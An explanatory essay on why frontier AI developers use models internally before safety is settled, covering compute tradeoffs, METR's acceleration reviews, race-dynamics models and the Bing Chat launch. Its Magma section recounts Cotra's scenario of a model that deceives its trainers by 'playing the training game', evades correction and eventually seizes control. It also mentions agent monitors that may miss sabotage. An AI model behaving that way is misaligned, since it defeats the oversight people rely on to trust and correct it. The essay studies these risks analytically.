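# Why frontier AI companies deploy their most capable models before safety is settled

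## What a company can do with a newly trained model

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Once such a company has a new model, it can sell it to industry, use it on scientific problems, or run many copies of it to help build a better one. Safety is settled when the developer has finished its risk assessment and can show, to itself and to outside checkers, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies usually start using a model before that point. The temptation to do this is greatest with a researcher-level model, one that can do the work of its developer's best researchers.

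### From training to release

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for completing them. Both stages use compute, the computing capacity that training shares with research and serving customers. Developers also test the model during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how the company's researchers use AI, counts writing evaluations and catching misaligned behaviour (aims or actions the developer did not intend) as part of the work of training a model.

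The company can then give the model to its own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. External deployment makes it available to people outside, whether free or paid. A company can also restrict external deployment to selected customers or testers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model but opened it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

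That makes six weeks of purely internal use. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the internal stage has shortened since, citing the three weeks of testing before GPT-5. But that figure counts only from when an outside tester received access, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Newer evidence suggests otherwise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by 5 November, so the oldest had been internal for at least three months.

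The version staff use often differs from the one customers later see. It may lack the safety filters and have access to the company's code, training systems and even model weights, the files of numbers that make up a model.

### Sale, science and the next model

A company must deploy a model externally to sell it, and revenue starts with the first customers. Customers benefit too, and the 58 that Anthropic interviewed in 2026 more often valued higher output and better service than lower costs, according to *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the results. But rivals can also buy the model, so Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research.

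A company can do scientific research with a model it never releases, but this work earns money more slowly. A model may produce a proof or a candidate drug in hours, but mathematicians then have to check the proof, and laboratories and clinics have to test the drug, which can take years. The developer gets credit early and perhaps, much later, a share in a product. Most of the benefit goes to the scientific field and eventually to patients or industry.

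A company can also use many copies of the model to develop the next one without releasing it. This produces a more capable successor in months rather than years, and at first only the developer has it. According to Stix and colleagues, the economic incentive is that the model automates the work of the company's own researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour, so whoever is ahead can use the lead to get further ahead. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same, and it is "full" if no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for the full version and adds, "We are not there yet".

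Developers also argue that this use benefits the public. OpenAI argues in a post that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, and that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that safety work may not keep pace.

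### One stock of compute and staff time

These uses draw on the same chips. OpenAI reported that on 7 August 2026, after early signs that its unreleased model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the graphics processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had held about a quarter of those processors. Researchers had found other work for most of the freed processors, so a restriction on one model sets the company back less than it seems to and slows its research as a whole less than one might hope.

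This shift was between research projects, but the same hardware could also be shifted between research and serving paying customers, and some policy proposals depend on this. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes that once automated research passes a risk threshold, incentives should move compute and talent out of it and into serving users, building applications, or making the research safer.

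Safety work competes for the same compute and gets a small share of it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026, when safety received about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic rightly cautions that safety research can take a lot of time but little compute. An outside review of how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety would help. According to Globaia, Anthropic planned one but dropped it before the reviewers reached a conclusion.

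Staff time may be scarcer still. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at Anthropic (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that goes into setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. One engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint. Time that engineers spend reviewing code for the next model is unavailable for helping customers or examining suspicious test results.

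### What it takes to settle safety

A developer tests the model against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. It adds safeguards where the results require them, writes up the remaining risk, and sometimes lets outsiders review the case. The safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, securing the weights against theft, and monitoring what agents do. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on its main internal platform before it takes effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and humans see about 50 of them. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that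 the monitor misses things.

The company itself decides what to do with a newly trained model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Laws in California and New York require developers to plan for the risks of internal use but set no minimum standard for the plan.

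Many of these practices were developed around public release, which is too late to address some risks. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, points out that thieves can steal a model before any customer has used it, employees can misuse it, and a misaligned agent can sabotage research inside the company. METR calls on companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

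Even after a model has been tested, competent people may disagree about what the results show. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey, and the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of evidence gathered after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

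Thresholds written in ordinary language allow another kind of dispute, in which people roughly agree on a number but disagree about what it commits the company to. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a marked speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was more hesitant in the confidential version, where it put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

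### How near current models are to researcher level

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. The claim about the intern rests on OpenAI's own measurements. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers it could replace. Among tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range that an AI classifier judged successful, over half needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

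Anthropic followed later that month with its R&D Automation Index, which it built from internal work records such as Slack messages. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and over 90 percent at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5. The index is also a company's measurement of itself, and it covers how much of the work AI does but not how good the ideas are.

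*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and access to the open web. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

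Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unused. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when given one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The more serious limit is that Anthropic has since trained several stronger models.

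The best outside evidence so far, which includes those newer models, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists three weaknesses in the estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

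Staff with access to the strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If progress has only doubled, then either the staff overestimate their productivity or something else is limiting research. Probably both are true to some degree. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that METR's findings show AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Current models therefore fall short of researcher level, chiefly in judgement, but they already make researchers considerably faster.

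Whether that speed-up can feed on itself is a separate question, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give it a precise form. Call the quality of training methods "algorithmic efficiency": the less compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, the higher it is. Three elasticities matter, each being the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent:

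- *a*: how much the rate of new improvements changes as efficiency rises, given that easy ideas run out
- *b*: how much the rate of new improvements rises with the capability of the AI that helps to find them
- *c*: how much that capability rises with efficiency

Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. If the sum is below 1, progress dies out unless the company keeps adding staff and compute. In older industries *a* alone is well below 1, so acceleration depends on the feedback loop through AI, *b* × *c*.

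Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the condition holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the gain since coding agents arrived at 9 percent and rising. That figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may overstate the help, but the paper also predates METR's findings on Anthropic's newest models. The loop can also weaken if AI helps with only some parts of research, because the remaining human work becomes the limit. Compute for experiments or for running the agents may become a limit too. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks along with most of the evidence that METR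 found most informative. McCandlish said this was because the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

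## The Magma scenario and a model of competing developers

No company has announced a researcher-level model, so any account of what a developer would do with one is partly guesswork. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra described a detailed scenario in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do whatever a human scientist can do from a desk. She concluded that, on certain assumptions, misaligned AI more likely than not ends up taking control from humans. Readers who doubt that ending can still learn from how Magma, a well-meaning company, gives Alex more and more to do because Alex keeps behaving well.

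### What Magma does with Alex

Magma pretrains Alex on text and video, then trains it to imitate people working at computers. Next, Magma uses reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles and games to software and business advice, with rewards based on human judgments or automatic scores. Throughout this stage, Alex stays on Magma's servers and cannot use the internet freely.

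Cotra makes three assumptions. Under "racing forward", Magma trains the most powerful model it can and does not stop before its models could defeat humanity if they were so inclined. Under "naive safety effort", it works hard to make its model Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. The third assumption is that the same training method, with bigger models and harder tasks, eventually produces a model that can advance science by itself. Cotra finds this plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, though she expects competition to push companies toward both behaviors. She thinks that if a very powerful model is possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and everyone else will feel some pressure to build it first.

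Once Alex passes its safety tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it to the internet. The copies design chips and robots, write software for training AI, and do other work that matters to Magma's profits. Some may get money to invest or machinery to operate. Most of this is internal deployment because the copies work for Magma, although the results reach the outside world.

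The work then helps Magma expand and improve Alex. Better chips let Magma run more copies on the same budget, and it uses profits from improved products, trading or drug research to buy more chips. Research on AI makes each copy cheaper to run and more capable. Selling, science and building the next model compete for chips in the short term but support one another over time. Magma's staff gradually lose track of what the copies are doing and have to judge them by rough signs, such as whether profits are rising. By then, Cotra argues, a model that wants high rewards, or almost anything else, would do better by seizing control than by continuing to please people.

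The story assumes one giant training run and a sharp separation between the laboratory and the outside world. Cotra expected a more gradual process, in which companies would use weaker models for research all along, and she was not convinced that this would be much safer. Development has been closer to the gradual version, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on AI-assisted research show.

### How many copies one training run pays for

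The huge number of copies follows from the way models use compute. By a common approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) for every token, or word fragment, of training data. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for every token. Training costs more because the computer has to work out how to adjust each parameter as well as make the prediction. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

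- Training the model costs 6 × *N* × *D* operations.
- Running it costs 2 × *N* operations per token.
- The compute of one training run therefore buys 6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens of work.

The size of the model cancels out, so the compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens is enough to process 45 trillion tokens when running it. A copy that works around the clock at 10 tokens a second processes about 315 million tokens a year, which makes the total about 143,000 copy-years. If training took three months and Magma then used the same chips to run Alex for another three, it could run roughly 570,000 copies at once, which is within Cotra's range. Cotra notes in a footnote that the more compute a model took to train, the more chips its developer has for running copies of it.

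This calculation leaves out several things that would lower the number. Chips usually achieve less of their theoretical speed when they generate text than when they train. Each token takes more compute when a model has to keep a long document or a long history of its own work in context, and an agent spends many of its tokens reading or reasoning before it produces anything useful. Experiments and paying customers need chips too. The calculation also leaves out two things that would raise the number. It ignores the compute that went into reinforcement learning, and a large developer owns more chips than it uses for any one run.

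A copy-year also does not equal a year of a researcher's work. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so the hundred-thousandth copy adds far less than the first. Many copies would be waiting at any given moment, as Anthropic's agents already are for most of their session time. Still, even if only one percent of the copies did useful research, Magma would have several thousand extra researchers from the day it finished training the model.

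### Why good test results encourage wider use

Magma tests Alex much as companies test models today. Human judges reward honest and helpful behaviour and penalise the rest. When researchers find a bad habit, such as deceptive answers to certain questions, they write training examples that give Alex a chance to repeat it, penalise Alex when it does, and then check its behaviour on held-out examples. Cotra expects that, after enough of this training, no test Magma can devise will show Alex acting deceitfully or harmfully.

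The same process makes Alex fit to sell by removing prejudiced speech and stopping the model from erratically deleting a customer's code. A company that cared about safety in general but wasn't worried about a takeover would then feel that deploying Alex was responsible and good for the world.

An honest model could pass, but so could one that understands how its training works and does whatever earns the most reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Wherever the judges hold a false belief, the second model earns more reward by agreeing with them than the honest one does by correcting them. In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex would score better by keeping quiet if it discovered that the earth goes round the sun. While people can watch and correct the models, both behave well in most situations, and penalizing the second when it is caught may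 only teach it to be more patient.

So a clean record fits both the hopeful and the worried view. Cotra expects companies to prefer the hopeful one, because a model like Alex could cure diseases and raise living standards, and because companies that wait may lose a great deal to rivals. She adds that shutting Alex down after a warning sign could be extremely costly for Magma if competitors were about to deploy a similar model.

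Some researchers have told Cotra that training might favour honest models anyway, because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy. She finds those arguments unconvincing but says she is not confident in her own conclusion. Her point about tests needs less support than her prediction of a takeover, because it requires only that an honest model and a calculating one would get the same results. Magma's tests measure only behaviour, so they cannot rule this out. Tests that examined a model's internal workings might do better, and Cotra counts them among the measures that go beyond a naive effort.

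### Action risk and inaction risk

If Magma does doubt its tests, it could keep Alex switched off. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the time, took up her scenario at this point and assumed that Magma had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable model. He distinguishes "action risk", the danger that Magma deploys a misaligned model, from "inaction risk", the danger that Magma holds back and someone less careful deploys first.

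Karnofsky argues that Magma should make its own model, Alex, as safe as it can and then use it to protect the world from other developers' models. Alex could strengthen defences against misaligned systems, do alignment research that Magma shares with competitors, help governments enforce agreements, or suggest better plans. Karnofsky also imagines an international agency that monitors AI projects and can act against dangerous ones.

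This gives a company a reason to deploy that is unrelated to profit. The strength of that reason depends on how deployment affects the rival. Suppose, for illustration, that deploying Alex carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If Magma holds back, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival deploys a model that carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Holding back then carries a 16 percent risk (0.8 × 0.2), so deploying seems safer at 10 percent.

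But if the rival remains as dangerous after Magma deploys, the total risk rises to about 24 percent, because the world then faces both dangers. Deploying reduces the total only if Magma uses Alex to cut the rival's contribution from 16 percent to below about 7 percent. A developer that deploys Alex only to sell subscriptions cannot claim to be reducing inaction risk.

Each developer also estimates these numbers for itself. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will estimate its own risk as low and theirs as high, and the rivals may be doing the same. Karnofsky warns that people are naturally biased toward thinking the world is better off if they go first. He considers it a last resort to knowingly deploy a dangerous model on the grounds that someone else's would be worse.

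### A race between two developers

Karnofsky takes the rival's carelessness as given, but a rival may be careless because Magma is close behind it or just ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which every team chooses its precautions with the others in mind.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

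A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level *s*. To overtake, the trailing team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. It can do one of two things:

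- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the trailing team can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, so that is what it can expect.

The rival gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means *s* is no more than Δ / *e*. The safety level *s* is also the leader's chance of success, so the leader wants it as high as possible, but the rival will undercut the leader if *s* is above Δ / *e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ / *e* is more than 1.

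With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The trailing team could then overtake by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be 0.3, the same as if it let the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

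This is the same rule that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. When µ is less than *e*, no lead is big enough for complete safety. The average gap between two teams is µ / 3, so the average safety level is µ / (3*e*) and the average risk is 1 − µ / (3*e*). Their general formula for the overall risk with *n* teams, 1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)), gives the same result when *n* is 2.

A longer lead makes it easier for Magma to be cautious. Developers can use this to justify internal deployment. Magma, for example, could argue that if Alex helps it pull ahead, it can be more careful later. The model supports this argument only because its race ends with the first powerful AI, so a team can use its lead only for safety. A real developer can also use its lead to get further ahead.

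A lead may also be worth less than it appears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. In the model, the frontrunner's chance of winning falls toward one half as the technology becomes less predictable. If both countries pause and the uncertainty is as large as the lead, the frontrunner wins about 73 percent of the time. The size of the leads between today's developers is also disputed.

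### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know less. In one version nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
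| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If it lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1 in *n* cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of µ / (*e* × *n*), again with a maximum of 1.

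A trailing team that can see the leader's capability knows exactly how far it would have to cut its precautions to win for certain, so a leader with a narrow advantage has to cut its own to keep the rival from trying. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can take more precautions, up to complete safety. In the first row, teams without information are already completely safe, so information can only reduce safety.

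As the third row shows, it is sometimes more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety even if its rival is weaker still. This matters most when µ is low, meaning that skill counts for little compared with cutting corners. As µ rises, it becomes unlikely that every team is weak, and the danger falls quickly.

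In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also supports the general pattern. In its model, dividing the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

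Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity, which is a reason for developers not to keep everything secret. Developers also cannot return to ignorance of each other's capabilities, since anyone can test a rival's released models. They can still hide the model they are using internally.

### Whether customers pay for safety

There are no customers in the race model, and precautions do nothing but slow a team down. In most industries a company that sells dangerous products loses business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, drew on the economics of product safety to explain when this works. Their account comes down to five conditions:

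- The company knows how safe its product is.
- Customers can find out too, either before they buy or from the harm the product does after release.
- Customers prefer safer products and will pay more for them, or refuse to buy unsafe ones.
- The company bears the cost of the harm it causes, including harm to people who never bought the product, through lost reputation, lawsuits or regulation.
- The company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough that these costs matter to it.

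AI does badly on most of these. A buyer cannot inspect a large neural network, just as a passenger cannot inspect the software in an aeroplane. The developer often cannot predict the model's failures either, because it does not fully understand how the model reaches its decisions. Customers could wait to see which products cause harm, but waiting does not help if the first serious failure is irreversible. Much of the damage may also fall on outsiders, and lawsuits cannot recover more than the company can pay. A developer therefore has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

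Askell and colleagues compare AI with pharmaceuticals. Being first to market is also valuable there, but drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think this is most likely because regulation and liability already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. That suggests the market can reward safety in AI if governments first put substantial work into regulation and liability. Microsoft made a similar point about its own business when it asked for regulation of facial recognition. A company that pays for safeguards against misuse may earn too little from them if its competitors do not have to pay for them too.

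The paper appeared before general-purpose chatbots had a mass market, so it predicts customer behavior rather than measuring it. Customers do care about some kinds of safety. They will not keep using a model that deletes their files or insults their clients, so Magma trains those faults out of Alex. But they cannot tell an honest Alex from one that is playing the training game. A developer that advertises its caution may win business and even draw its rivals into a "race to the top", as Anthropic hopes, but developers will tend to compete on the kinds of safety that buyers can see.

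Askell and colleagues also question how much developers gain by being first. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and some studies find that they often do better than the pioneer. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry. Even a race with no finishing line may become safer over time, because the further ahead the leader gets, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. This agrees with the formula of lead divided by enmity, but it helps little while several developers are close together.

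### Whether fear of disaster restrains developers

A developer that causes a disaster will suffer from it too, but this may not be enough to keep it careful. In the race model, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet the winner still takes the risk because the alternative is to let a rival win.

Enmity compares those two losses. If losing to a rival is a tenth as bad as a disaster, enmity is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. A strong enough fear of disaster would therefore solve the problem in this model, but the trailing team has to be the one that feels it, because the calculation above uses that team's enmity, not the leader's. Even if Magma greatly fears a catastrophe, it still has to guard against a rival that fears losing more, or that does not believe in the danger. In 2022 Cotra found that many AI researchers thought a takeover unlikely and easy to prevent.

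The protection a team gets from caution also depends on who is harmed when another team is careless. In the race modeled in *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that skips precautions may suffer a setback and lose what it has gained, but careful teams are unaffected, so a team's caution protects it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careful team loses everything if a careless one wins and fails, so its caution doesn't protect it from other teams' mistakes. Inaction risk exists only in this second kind of race. A leaked customer database is an example of the first kind of harm, and an AI takeover is an example of the second. Developers may therefore draw the wrong lesson about rare and very large accidents from their experience with ordinary ones.

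### Rivals that meet again and again

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be only once. Real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other, but this does less to encourage caution if faster teams also earn more in every round. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide each round's product income according to how fast they are developing, so a careful team earns less throughout the race.

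Repetition is more useful if developers can make their own restraint depend on everyone else's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, lower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

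The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single "effective hazard". Its two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, two firms that start level with safety research will not stay level with it, because either one gains by racing. If the hazard is above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

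Between the cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9. If a firm with a slight lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make racing the better choice. If the rival slowed down too, both firms would be better off. So developers that say they would slow down if others did may be sincere.

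Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9 in the same example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms will hold back when the danger is much smaller. This is partly because a firm that keeps pace with safety research can now advance almost as fast as one that races. But racing can persist if the hazard is low enough, however fast safety research becomes.

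In one version of the arrangement, each firm keeps its capabilities level with safety research as long as the other does, and both race forever if either stops. This works only if they can see each other's progress. Suppose a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them six months later. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that secretly races during those months gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed development before its rival finds out. When the hazard lies between the cutoffs, restraint can fail if the delay is long enough. Internal deployment creates this kind of delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers might benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

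On this point, Askell and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's capabilities usually adds to the danger. They differ because a developer in a single race can use that knowledge only to work out how many precautions to drop, but over many rounds it can also reward restraint and punish cheating. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress makes competition more like a single race. A researcher-level model like Alex could have this effect, because if its copies can do years of research in a few months, Magma's rivals may learn of the company's lead too late to respond.

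## Consumer releases from Bing Chat to GPT-4o, 2023 to 2025

In the race model, a team that is behind can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Microsoft was behind in web search in early 2023. Its search engine, Bing, handled less than 10 percent of desktop searches in the United States, against 84 percent for Google (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had become very popular within weeks of its launch in November 2022. Microsoft wanted the same technology in Bing before Google could respond.

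### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft presented a version of Bing that answered questions in conversation. Bass (2023) reported that the company hoped to gain ground on Google by being first. According to the transcript of that day's investor call, *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (Microsoft, 2023), advertisers had spent over half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40 percent of it on search, so each percentage point of the search market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told an analyst that having a small share let Microsoft experiment and release features quickly. The small share also gave the company less to lose if the chatbot misbehaved. Three days later, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quoted Nadella as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance".

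Microsoft had some warning of trouble from a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, described posts on a Microsoft forum in which one tester complained that the bot had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and another wanted Microsoft to remove it or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what they were talking about. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates these problems to November 2022, three months before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

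Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cautioned Microsoft against putting GPT-4, its newest model, into Bing without further training. The two companies had a joint safety board to review models before release. According to a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there and later confirmed it. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the episode in many hours of briefings to OpenAI's board, and one director learned of it from an employee as she left a meeting.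 Skipping a review that both companies had set up for this purpose is harder to excuse than overlooking a few forum posts.

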